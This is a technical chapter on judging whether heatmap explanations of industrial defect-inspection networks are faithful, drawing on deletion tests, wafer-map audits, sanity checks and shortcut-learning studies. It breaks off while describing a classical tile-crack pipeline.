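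Petsiuk and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2018 between "first-person" explanations, which are meant to show the evidence behind the model's own decision, and "third-person" ones, for which developers train an additional model on human explanations. A language model that explains the decision from the photograph gives a third-person account. If the classifier were replaced with another that reached the same verdict for a different reason, a language model given only the photograph and the verdict would receive the same input, so it would have no basis for a different explanation.

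Giving the language model the heatmap as well links its text to the classifier, but only through the heatmap. If Grad-CAM highlights the wrong corner, the text may describe that corner, or it may describe the visible scratch instead. The text also tends to add detail that the heatmap lacks. For example, it can describe a 32-pixel block of red as "a fine scratch along the edge", although nothing in the block distinguishes the scratch from the edge. To make the text checkable, developers can store the language model's exact inputs with each report and separate statements about the part, which an inspector can verify by looking at it, from statements about the classifier.

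## Whether a heatmap shows what the network used

A heatmap is faithful if it shows what the network used to reach its output, and plausible if it looks right to a person. A map can have either property without the other. Suppose a network rejects a cracked casting because of a mark on the fixture beside it. A faithful map would highlight the mark, and an inspector would probably think the map was broken. A map that highlighted the crack would look more convincing, but the engineer couldn't tell from it that the network had used the mark.

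Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) argue in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* that an explanation needs to be both faithful and plausible, because an unfaithful map has no real connection to the model and an implausible one may mean nothing to its reader. Faithfulness has to come first when checking a network, but nobody can judge it by eye, since being able to outline the defect on a part doesn't tell a person what the network used. Researchers therefore test a map indirectly, by changing the regions it highlights and recording how the network's output changes.

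### Deletion and insertion tests

In a deletion test, software ranks the pixels of an image by their heatmap score, removes them from the highest downwards, and records the network's confidence in its original verdict after each step. If the map is faithful, the confidence collapses early. The usual summary is the area under the resulting curve:

deletion area = ∫₀¹ P(c | image without its top-ranked fraction f) df

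Here c is the class that the network originally predicted. Suppose two maps of the same part give these confidences:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The area is the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring values, multiplied by the step of 0.25. Map A gives 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.25, and map B gives 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.7 + 0.45 + 0.2) = 0.55. The lower area indicates the more faithful map. The quarter of the pixels that map A ranked highest contained most of the evidence for the verdict, while map B ranked many unimportant pixels first.

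An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the score curve is better. Some researchers reverse the order of removal in the deletion test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first, so a higher deletion score is better. Readers therefore need to know the order of removal to interpret a deletion score.

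The areas also have no fixed scale, because confidence starts at a different level in each network and usually falls at some point whatever order the pixels are removed in. A natural baseline is the area from removing pixels in random order. If that area is 0.50, map B does worse than a random order.

### The wafer-map audit

Jia and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind in industrial inspection. They used WM-811K, a public collection of 811,457 semiconductor wafer maps. Of these, 172,950 are labeled with one of nine classes, such as "scratch", "edge ring" and "none". Each pixel stands for background, a working chip or a failed chip. Wafers from the same manufacturing lot tend to resemble each other, so the team put all wafers from a lot in the same training, validation or test set.

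They trained four architectures. DenseNet121 is a plain CNN, and ResNet18+CBAM is a CNN with an added attention module. ViT-Tiny is a standard vision transformer. Swin-Tiny is also a transformer, but it computes attention within small windows and ends in a grid of feature maps, much like a CNN, so Grad-CAM can work on it. They trained each architecture with three random seeds, replacing one Swin-Tiny seed because the run failed to learn. They ran the tests in 20 steps on 198 wafers per trained network, or 594 per architecture. They set removed pixels to zero, the value for the background outside the wafer.

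| Network and method | Balanced accuracy | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.480 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.511 |

The vision transformer had the lowest deletion area with every seed and in eight of the nine classes. The exception was "near-full", where the defect covers almost the whole wafer, leaving little to locate.

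In a test with one seed per architecture, Grad-CAM ranked pixels slightly better than random order on ResNet18+CBAM and worse on DenseNet121. The test removed pixels in ranked order and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.486 on ResNet18+CBAM, against 0.498 for random order, and 0.544 on DenseNet121, against 0.508. Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny scored 0.221, against 0.480 for random order. Removing the top 10% of pixels lowered ViT-Tiny's confidence by 0.49, but ResNet18+CBAM's by only 0.05.

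Grad-CAM on ResNet18+CBAM highlighted nearly the same area in the upper left corner of the example wafers from all nine classes. A single wafer with a defect in that corner would have made the method look excellent. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) makes this point about applied papers in its own field, which typically print a few maps, so the reader can't tell an informative map from one that highlights the same part of every image. Maps that stay consistent when the image changes slightly aren't necessarily informative either. When Jia and colleagues slightly rotated or shifted the wafers or added noise to them, DenseNet121's maps stayed more similar on average than ViT-Tiny's, but a map that highlights the same area regardless of the defect would also stay similar.

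The CNNs evidently depended on particular pixels that Grad-CAM had not found. When the team applied RISE to one network of each architecture, all four deletion areas fell to between 0.091 and 0.130. When they applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, its deletion area rose to 0.492, about the same as random. ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy does not seem to explain its earlier good score, because the networks ranked in the same order on the 140 wafers that all four classified correctly.

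Jia and colleagues explain the result with their native-readout hypothesis, which holds that a method should do better if it reads the quantities the network uses to route information, as Rollout does with attention weights. Reading only the last layer's attention gave 0.367, between Rollout and Grad-CAM, so the number of layers mattered too. But RISE reads nothing inside the network and still did best, so the hypothesis is more useful for choosing among quick methods than for finding the most faithful one. RISE may also have had an advantage here because it builds its maps by setting pixels to zero, as this deletion test does.

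The ranking did not survive a change in that damage. With one seed each, the team repeated the test but blurred the selected pixels instead of zeroing them:

| Network | Area with blur | Area with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM | 0.559 | 0.486 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.681 | 0.544 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.693 | 0.221 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.700 | 0.440 |

ResNet18+CBAM went from third place to first, and the two transformers came last. Jia and colleagues note that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips may leave enough of it for the network to recognise, which penalises a heatmap that located the cluster precisely. That is a good reason to set pixels to zero on wafers instead of blurring them. It is less useful for photographs of brushed steel, where neither a black patch nor a blurred one looks like unscratched steel.

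### The same test on product photographs

The team also ran the audit on MVTec AD, a public set of 5,354 photographs in 15 categories, including carpet, leather and metal nuts. They took networks pretrained on everyday images, trained them to separate good products from defective ones, and tested the maps on 200 defective products with a single random seed.

| Network | Deletion area, own method | Deletion area, RISE | Overlap with defect (IoU), own method |
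|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

Almost all the wafer results are reversed. Attention Rollout has the worst deletion area of the four native methods, and RISE scores worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that use it, even with a finer grid of masks. Rollout's maps nevertheless overlap best with the real defects, so the most plausible maps are also the least faithful by deletion area.

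Jia and colleagues suspect that pretraining gave the architectures different internal features, and that ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy may have added to the effect. RISE's area of 0.938 on DenseNet121 means that the network's confidence in "defective" averaged about 94% as the product was removed from the image. A simpler problem may also have contributed, because a network trained to spot damage could easily take a ragged hole for a defect, and its confidence would then stay high however good the map was. This can't fully explain the results, since removing the regions Grad-CAM highlighted for ResNet18+CBAM did lower that network's confidence.

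Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their 594 measurements per architecture come from only three trained networks, so the confidence intervals understate the uncertainty. They also note that the main comparison included only one native method per architecture, and that the experiments only partly separate the several differences between rollout and Grad-CAM, such as rollout's finer grid. They therefore do not rank explanation methods in general. They treat faithfulness as a property of a particular combination of model, explanation method and way of removing pixels, and recommend that companies report all three.

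### Images the network has never seen

The main objection to deletion tests is that they produce images unlike anything in the training set. A drop in confidence may be due to this damage rather than the importance of the missing pixels. Cohen and colleagues showed this by removing pixels at random. Most of each picture was still easy to recognise, but a CNN and a transformer both changed their predictions. Even when a heatmap guided the deletion or blurring, the new prediction was sometimes odd, such as "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain".

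The arrangement of the removed pixels also affects the score. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that the network's confidence falls partly because the removed pixels are informative and partly because they are isolated. Methods that produce scattered maps may therefore score too well. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, deletion, blurring and filling with the average colour all ranked SmoothGrad first on CNNs. Their own measure, which avoids obvious damage to the image, favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad.

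This could affect the wafer audit, because Rollout marks scattered spots and Grad-CAM marks one smooth blob. Scatter alone can't explain Rollout's low area, since a random order is even more scattered and scored 0.480 on the same network. But scatter may have made random removal look too good compared with Grad-CAM. A fairer control would move the Grad-CAM blob to a random position without changing its shape.

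Hooker and colleagues responded to this objection in 2019 with ROAR, which also removes the highlighted pixels from the training images and retrains the network so that the damage is familiar to it. According to the summary in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better than random. However, the retrained network is not the one on the production line, and it may have learned to use evidence that the original ignored.

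Other researchers keep the network unchanged and look for a less conspicuous way to fill in the removed pixels. A later test, ROAD, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise. Cohen and colleagues used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to repaint the most highlighted 10 to 50% of the image as the network's second most likely class. The map scores only if the network then switches to that class. This separated real maps from random ones more clearly than deletion or blurring did. The resulting ranking also agreed better with people's preferences. The team counts this in the method's favour, though strictly it is evidence about plausibility.

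Repainting is harder to apply in a factory. Cohen and colleagues had to leave out classes that Stable Diffusion could not draw, and it may also be unable to draw an inclusion in rolled steel. If the parts always lie in the same position, an engineer could instead copy the matching patch from an image of a good part.

For transformers there is a neater solution, attention masking, which drops a patch from the network's calculation instead of painting over it. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared it with ordinary fills on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. These are some of their deletion areas:

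| Way of removing patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Lowest intensity in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Gradient Attention Rollout is a version of Rollout that uses gradients to make the map class-specific. With black patches, neither method is clearly better than chance, whereas with attention masking the gap from chance is wide. Poolpol and colleagues write that fixed fills make the methods perform much like random masking, but their figures support this only for black. The same two methods led under every fill. The choice of fill therefore made less difference here than on the wafers, although this is a single classifier with an accuracy of only 57%.

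A different objection applies even if the altered images look natural. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) show that a network can return to its original verdict on a partly restored image through different internal processing from that used on the intact image. They optimised maps for the insertion score and got the highest scores of any method they tested, but the maps were noisy and fragmented. They then repeated the insertion test after switching off channels that had supported the verdict on the intact image, enough to halve the network's confidence where possible. On two CNNs, the maps kept roughly 80% of their score.

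Zhang and McMillan conclude that a good insertion score is necessary for a faithful map but not sufficient. Their result is most worrying for methods that developers tune to that score. Grad-CAM and Rollout don't use it, so they are less likely to get a high score with an unfaithful map, but a high score still doesn't prove that the network used the regions the map highlights.

### Sanity checks and manipulated maps

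An older test changes the network instead of the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once, and recomputed the heatmaps. A map that helps with debugging should depend on what the network has learned. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. A second test compared the maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

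According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested fully passed. Guided backpropagation failed. Forcher and colleagues acknowledge this in their study of coating defects at Bosch, where the method had marked all three faulty areas on the example part. A scratch has sharp edges, so a method that mostly traces edges would mark it even on an untrained network.

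Later work made these failures harder to interpret. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of pure noise do very well on the check, because two independent noise maps never resemble each other. They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much unchanged. If the early layers don't respond to plain background, the layers above can't make it important, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure after randomisation. When they tested the methods by hiding parts of the image instead, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, reversing the ranking from the randomisation check.

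The choice of task also affects whether a method passes the sanity check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. The paper still holds that maps that don't depend on a model shouldn't be used to debug it. A map that stays the same after every weight has changed is still a warning sign, but the amount of change is a poor way to rank methods.

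Researchers also found that changes to an image too small for a person to see can alter the heatmap without changing the network's top prediction. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) instead manipulates the network so that it classifies real images as before but produces misleading heatmaps. This is possible because a gradient also measures the network's response to changes that never occur in real images, and a developer can adjust that response without affecting how the network classifies real ones. The paper's remedy is to remove the parts of the gradient that correspond to such changes before drawing the heatmap.

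This kind of sabotage is unlikely on a company's own production line, but the risk matters more to an assessor who receives a supplier's network along with convincing heatmaps.

### When two methods disagree

Different methods often highlight different parts of one image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which methods that people treat as interchangeable had median rank correlations below 0.5. (A value of 1 means that two methods rank the features identically, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.)

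Much of this disagreement is expected, because the methods define "contribution" differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore advises first checking that both methods explain the same output score, divide the image into equally fine regions and define a missing feature the same way. But if Integrated Gradients gives different rankings on repeated runs with identical settings, the method itself is unstable.

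A single method can also give different explanations when an engineer changes its settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) discusses the choice of baseline and notes that black is a poor substitute for "absent" in some fields. The choice seems to matter in steel inspection too, given how far DeepLIFT's score fell when a blurred reference replaced a black one.

Several gradient-based methods can share the same error, so a vote among methods is not a good way to judge whether a heatmap shows what the network used. Agreement between Grad-CAM and the similar Grad-CAM++, for example, adds little evidence. Jia and colleagues recommend comparing a CNN's Grad-CAM maps with both a random order and RISE. Given their results with blur, it would be sensible to repeat the comparison with a second fill and to distrust any map that beats the random order with only one of the two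 fills.

### Classifying from the highlighted region alone

If a heatmap marks the evidence for a verdict, that evidence should be enough to reach it again. Müller, Thoß and colleagues at TU Dresden tested this with people and a network in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*. They used 60 photographs of scenes, not industrial parts, and hid all but 5% of each behind a black mask. They chose the visible 5% using one of four sources: where earlier participants had looked, what those participants had outlined as important, Grad-CAM, or XRAI, which combines Integrated Gradients scores over connected regions. They applied both attribution methods to the same ResNet-152.

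In the stricter of two classification experiments, 24 people saw a label and then a region, and decided whether the two matched. Wrong labels always came from the most similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The network chose among 365 classes and was scored as correct if the right one was among its top five.

| Source of the visible region | People's errors, objects | People's errors, indoor scenes | People's errors, landscapes | Network correct, objects | Network correct, landscapes |
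|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% | 5% |
| Outlines | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% | 0% |

The network recognised no indoor scenes at all from 5% of the image.

The two attribution methods compared largely the same way for people and for the network. Both did better with XRAI on objects, where Grad-CAM often uncovered the base of a lighthouse or windmill and left the more distinctive top hidden. On landscapes they did better with Grad-CAM, although the network succeeded on only three of 20 images with it and on none with XRAI. In a third experiment, 32 people rated how well each region depicted its class, and their ratings followed the same pattern.

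Participants and the network performed differently on the regions chosen by people. Participants did about equally well with gaze regions and outlines, but the network recognised 80% of objects from outlines and only 35% from gaze regions. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with the form of the gaze regions, which were often scattered blobs with sharp edges. People ignored the edges. The network's sensitivity to this kind of unfamiliar damage also complicates deletion tests.

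The network also did better with the human outlines than with the Grad-CAM or XRAI explanations of its own decisions. Those explanations may have missed pixels the network used, or a neatly cut-out lighthouse may be easier to recognize when the rest of the image is black. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The results also depended on the size of the region. On indoor scenes, people found XRAI's 5% regions the hardest to classify. For the network, XRAI became the best source once about 25% of the image was visible, and above 30% it reached a top-five accuracy of about 90%. Nobody tested people on the larger regions. Recognizing an office may require seeing more of the image than recognizing a lighthouse, and the same could be true of a worn coating compared with a single scratch.

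## Using explanations to find shortcuts and missed defects

An engineer debugging a network can use a heatmap even if it may be unfaithful, because it only has to suggest what to test next. In the usual argument, the heatmap highlights an area away from the defect, so the engineer suspects that the network has learned a shortcut. The engineer then changes the training images or procedure, and the new model works better on the production line.

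Researchers often call this kind of failure the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that people around 1900 believed could count. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Hans got about 90% of the answers right by reading the questioner's reactions. The paper's examples include classifiers that recognised horses by a copyright sign on the photographs and wolves by the snow around them. Such a classifier does well on test images that contain the same cue but fails without it.

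### From a misplaced highlight to a shortcut

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tests whether heatmaps reveal a shortcut by planting one. The textbook adds a 5-by-5-pixel white square to the top left corner of every training image of a car, but no cat image. The network learns to treat the square as evidence for a car. On test images with the square, Grad-CAM's heatmap peaks on the square every time, and a simpler saliency map peaks there in 96% of cases.

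On images without the square, Grad-CAM still peaks in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the other map. The textbook attributes this to the network's continuing reliance on the corner, which is plausible. But in the wafer audit by Jia and colleagues, Grad-CAM also kept highlighting one corner that had little effect on the network's confidence. When a map keeps highlighting one corner, the cause may therefore be a shortcut or the explanation method. In the textbook's example, the cause is known because the square was planted. The textbook warns that maps expose a shortcut "only if you know to check".

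A highlight away from the visible fault can also be legitimate. For example, a network has to use the edge of the part as well as the printed logo to detect that the logo is misaligned, and a missing weld has no defective region to highlight.

In *TinyDefectNet*, Shafiee, Famouri and colleagues (2021) used a single explanation to validate a small network for inspecting steel surfaces. The explanation covered the scratches in one image, and they took this as evidence that the network decides correctly. Of the 360 test images, 300 showed other kinds of defect.

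*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) points out that checking every map by hand is too laborious. If a fixture holds every part in the same position, an engineer can instead average the maps of several hundred images. A fixture mark that influences many verdicts should then show up as a bright spot in the averaged map. Averaging wouldn't work for parts that lie at random angles on a belt.

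### Shortcuts inside the defect region

A location map cannot separate a shortcut from a defect if both occupy the same pixels. On the circuit boards that Tziolas and colleagues studied, for example, a map that highlights the glue cannot show whether the model relied on the glue's colour or its amount.

A dependence can also be spread so thinly over the image that the map hardly shows it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found an example in MVTec AD, the set of product photographs Jia and colleagues also used. Their detector, D2Neighbors, is much simpler than a neural network. It compares a new image with images of good parts and computes an anomaly score from the squared pixel differences. It reached F1 scores above 0.9 on five kinds of product, and its pixel-level heatmaps fell largely on the real defects.

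Some of the score nevertheless came from the background, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a scratch covers 100 pixels and differs from a good part by 1 at each, while fine grain in the image makes 10,000 background pixels differ by 0.1 each.

- Scratch: 100 × 1² = 100
- Background: 10,000 × 0.1² = 100

The background contributes as much in total as the scratch, but each background pixel has only a hundredth of a scratch pixel's value on the heatmap. On a normal colour scale, the heatmap would show a bright scratch on a blank surface.

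To find out what the background contributed, Kauffmann and colleagues split each image into coarse and fine patterns, then added the patterns back together. This does not change the detector's output, but it lets LRP assign relevance to the patterns as well as to the pixels. Most of the background's contribution came from the finest patterns, which had nothing to do with the defects.

The team then replaced the software's crude method of shrinking images with one that smooths out fine grain. This improved the images, but the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80. In the made-up example, a threshold of 150 would catch the scratched part at a score of 200. Without the grain, the same part would score 100 and pass. Lowering the threshold would catch the part again, but an engineer who had seen only the bright scratch on the heatmap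 would have no reason to lower it.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that shortcuts are widespread in anomaly detectors and attributed them mainly to the structure of the models. Changing the training data, the usual remedy, may therefore not address the main cause. The paper also found that combining several flawed detectors reduced the problem.

Kauffmann and colleagues also found that the detector became more fragile when it summed plain differences instead of squared ones, and sturdier when it summed fourth powers. The example shows the same pattern. With plain differences, the background contributes 1,000 and the scratch 100, while with fourth powers the background contributes 1 and the scratch 100. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector based on a neural network, also performed noticeably worse after the change in resizing.

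### Retraining with explanations

Several projects have used explanations to improve models for industrial images. The models got better, but it is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed.

*Interactive Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Settings* (Gramelt, Höfer and Schmid, 2024) describes a system that selects an image with an uncertain prediction and shows a person the prediction with a heatmap. If the heatmap is wrong, the person marks the real defect. The software then makes extra training images by zooming in and out on the marked area, and retrains the network. For images that the network got wrong, the system can also add the most similar image with the same label and the most similar one with the opposite label. The work was supported by Porsche and used 1,300 images of castings and 413 of weld seams.

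They compared five ways of choosing new training images:

| New training images | Accuracy on castings, round 10 | Accuracy on welds, round 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Uncertain images | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Uncertain images and similar ones | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Uncertain images and defect close-ups | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Uncertain images, similar ones and close-ups | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Gramelt and colleagues simulated the user in this experiment by taking the correct defect area from existing annotations, whatever the heatmap looked like, so the heatmaps had no effect on training. The last row differs from the third only in the close-ups, which anyone with outlines of the defects could make without an explanation.

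The gain from the close-ups, one percentage point on castings and five on welds, is also uncertain. All the weld accuracies are multiples of 2.5 points, allowing for rounding, so the test set probably had about 40 images, and a five-point gain would be two welds. In a real trial, people would have had a lot to correct, because with the type of network used in the experiment, the brightest point of the map fell on the marked defect in only 20% of faulty welds and 51% of faulty castings.

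In *XEdgeAI*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2024) had an expert look at their model's heatmaps. The model outlines cables and three types of transmission tower in aerial photographs, so it finds equipment, not defects. The expert noticed that it overlooked thin cables and confused cables with road markings. The team widened the cable outlines in the training data by two pixels on each side and labelled the road markings as a separate, ignored category.

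On the largest of three networks, the average IoU rose from 84.97% to 86.35%. The changes were meant to help with cables, but cables improved by only 1.14 points, which accounts for about 0.3 points of the average gain. One type of tower gained 6.19 points and another lost 3.13. The team had not relabelled the towers, so changes this large suggest that chance differences between training runs played a part. However, cables improved on all three networks. In an earlier version of the project, described in *XAI-Enhanced Semantic Segmentation Models for Visual Quality Inspection* (Clement, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the same two changes raised cable IoU from 55.06% to 58.11% and left the towers almost unchanged.

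The label changes therefore probably helped, but the expert may not have needed heatmaps to think of them, because a segmentation model's output already shows where it has mistaken a road marking for a cable. Nguyen and colleagues also measured the improvement on the same validation images whose heatmaps they had read, so the expert had already seen where the model failed on those images.

In a second experiment, on substation equipment, the heatmaps showed weak responses to small, faint or cut-off objects. To address this, the team altered the training images in standard ways, such as flipping them, adding noise and changing the brightness, and the average IoU rose from 73.45% to 75.79%. Many engineers would have tried these changes anyway, and neither experiment included a team that worked without heatmaps for comparison.

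A third approach leaves people out and trains a network on heatmaps directly. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection*, first train an ordinary classifier and compute its saliency maps. They turn each map into a black-and-white mask and train a second network both to classify the image and to reproduce the mask:

total loss = λ × mask loss + (1 − λ) × classification loss

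The weight λ falls from 1 to 0 during training, which shifts the emphasis from the masks to the labels. On KolektorSDD2, a public set of industrial surface images, average precision (how well the network ranks defective parts above good ones) was 68.91% without maps and 93.94% with maps for all 246 defective training images.

This experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the explanation because it includes a comparison without maps. However, the paper barely explains that comparison, and its conclusion describes a different method. The baseline was also low, since an ordinary DenseNet in the same paper scored 85.02% with no more labels. The paper has no control network trained on meaningless masks, such as the saliency map of a different part, so the gain could come from the additional training task rather than the content of the maps. FullGrad and LayerCAM, which compute their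 maps quite differently, gave results within 0.02 points of each other.

Training on a network's own maps is also poorly suited to removing a shortcut. If the first network relies on a fixture mark and its maps are faithful, the masks will contain the mark. Nobody checks the masks before the second network trains on them, so it will learn to reproduce the mark.

### Flagging missed defects

Explanations could also help inspectors choose which passed parts to recheck, since nobody would otherwise review them. Dong and colleagues do this by comparing maps from Grad-CAM and FullGrad. Grad-CAM's "defect" map can cover damage that the network has missed, and FullGrad tends to mark anything that stands out from the background. The two maps should therefore overlap more on a part with a missed defect than on a good part, which has no defect for both to mark.

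The method turns the maps into black-and-white masks and computes

ΔIoU = IoU("defect" map, FullGrad) − IoU("good" map, FullGrad)

If the overlaps are 0.45 and 0.10, for example, ΔIoU is 0.35. The system flags every passed part with a ΔIoU above 0.2. A strengthened version first alters each image in two small steps that raise the "defect" score, to bring out faint defects.

The first test set, KolektorSDD, was too small to reveal much. The network had missed one defect, and the method caught it but also flagged 21 of 105 good parts. KolektorSDD2 has 110 defective and 894 good test images. Dong and colleagues tested two networks on it, a VGG16 and a VGG16 with an attention module (CBAM). The last column of this table shows how many missed defects random flagging would catch on average if it flagged parts at the same rate as the method flagged good ones.

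| Network and method | Missed defects caught | Good parts flagged | Caught by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, confidence below 0.95 | 2 of 19 | 13 of 887 (1.5%) | 0.3 |
| VGG16, ΔIoU | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 (7.2%) | 1.4 |
| VGG16, strengthened ΔIoU | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 (52.8%) | 10.0 |
| VGG16+CBAM, ΔIoU | 10 of 14 | 118 of 881 (13.4%) | 1.9 |
| VGG16+CBAM, strengthened ΔIoU | 14 of 14 | 631 of 881 (71.6%) | 10.0 |

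The basic method is clearly better than chance. ΔIoU caught 10 of the 19 missed defects, whereas flagging 7% of the parts at random would catch about 1. This result doesn't depend on whether the maps are faithful, because anyone can check the flagged parts.

The strengthened version caught all 14 missed defects, but it also flagged 631 of the 881 good parts (72%), which makes the result much less impressive. Flagging 72% of the parts at random would catch about 10 of the defects on average and all 14 only about once in a hundred attempts, so the method still adds some information. Compared with basic ΔIoU on the same network, it caught four more defects but flagged 513 more good parts. Many of the good parts it flagged had marks that resembled real defects.

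The paper reports this result as 100% recall, calculated after setting the flagged parts aside. To achieve this in practice, a reviewer would have to recognise the 14 defects among the 645 flagged parts. Only 2.2% of those parts are defective, compared with 1.6% of all the parts the network passed.

Dong and colleagues also conclude that the network's confidence is not an effective way to find its errors, but they tested only one confidence threshold, 0.95, which is not enough to show this. That threshold flagged 15 parts, while ΔIoU flagged 74, and just over 13% of the parts flagged by each method were real missed defects. A fair comparison would raise the confidence threshold until it also flagged 74 parts and then count the missed defects among them. Confidence might well find fewer, since the network had passed 17 of the 19 missed defects with a confidence of at least 0.95. It is still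 the obvious baseline, because flagging low-confidence passes in a two-class network amounts to lowering the threshold for rejecting a part and needs no heatmaps.

The review load would be heavier on a real line, where defects are rarer than in this test set. In the earlier example of 10,000 parts, the system passed 9,751 good parts and 5 defective ones. At the VGG16 rates, ΔIoU would flag about 704 of the good parts and catch two or three of the missed defects. That is roughly 270 checks for each defect found, which may be acceptable if a missed defect could bring down an aircraft. The strengthened version on the second network would flag nearly 7,000 good parts, so the factory might as well inspect every part by hand.

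### Testing what a map suggests

If many heatmaps highlight the same fixture mark, the engineer can copy the mark into photographs of 200 good parts and count how many the network rejects. Suppose rejections rise from 4 to 90, but only to 6 when the engineer pastes in a same-sized patch of ordinary background instead. Then the mark clearly affects the network's decision, whether or not the heatmaps were faithful. If rejections stay near 4, the highlight may be an artifact of the attribution method, although the mark could still matter in combination with something else.

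Colour, sharpness and resolution need a different test, because they are not confined to one region of the image. The engineer has to change the property across the whole image and measure missed defects and false rejects again, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with the resizing software. This test is worth running even when the heatmaps look right, because a model whose heatmap highlights the defect may still depend on one of these properties. Testing on photographs from a camera, lamp or production batch absent from the training data can also reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

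An engineer who uses a heatmap to find a remedy still doesn't know whether the remedy will work, or whether they needed the heatmap. To find out, a company could give two teams the same model, images and time, but give heatmaps to only one of them, and then test both retrained models on new parts.

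## Why a neural network cannot be adjusted like a classical image-processing pipeline

Inspection systems need adjusting all the time. A lamp ages, a supplier changes the finish, or a customer stops accepting scratches that used to pass. Reconfiguration means changing a system for a new product, defect or lighting condition by editing identifiable steps or parameters with predictable effects. Three tests show whether a change qualifies:

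- Identification: can the engineer find the step or parameter that has to change?
- Prediction: can the engineer tell beforehand roughly what the change will do?
- Containment: do the system's other verdicts stay as they were?

A system can fail all three and still find defects very well. Retraining a network often solves the problem too, but checking what else has changed takes much more work.

### A pipeline for cracks in tiles

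*Evolving processing pipelines for industrial imaging with Cartesian Genetic Programming* (Margraf, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that marks cracks in photographs of tiles. A search algorithm assembled the pipeline from standard operators in HALCON, an image-processing library made by MVTec.

| Step | Settings |
|---|---|
| Sobel edge filter | direction y, mask size 7 |
| Local threshold | window size 31 |
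| Closing | circle, A = 30, B = 16, C = −0.393 |
| Dilation | rectangle, A = 4, B = 3, 14 iterations |

The Sobel filter responds to sudden changes in brightness. MVTec's *sobel_amp* page gives the mask for vertical changes as the rows (1, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −2, −1). For each pixel, the software multiplies the brightness of the pixel and its neighbours by the matching mask values and adds up the results. An even surface gives 0. If the row above has a brightness of 200 and the row below 100, the result is 800 − 400 = 400, before any scaling. With the direction set to y, the filter responds strongly to horizontal cracks and hardly at all to vertical ones. An engineer can see this weakness in the settings before testing any tiles. At mask size 7, the software also smooths the image first, which suppresses grain but weakens very fine cracks.

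The local threshold decides which pixels to mark. MVTec's *local_threshold* page gives the formula

T = μ × (1 + k × (σ/R − 1))

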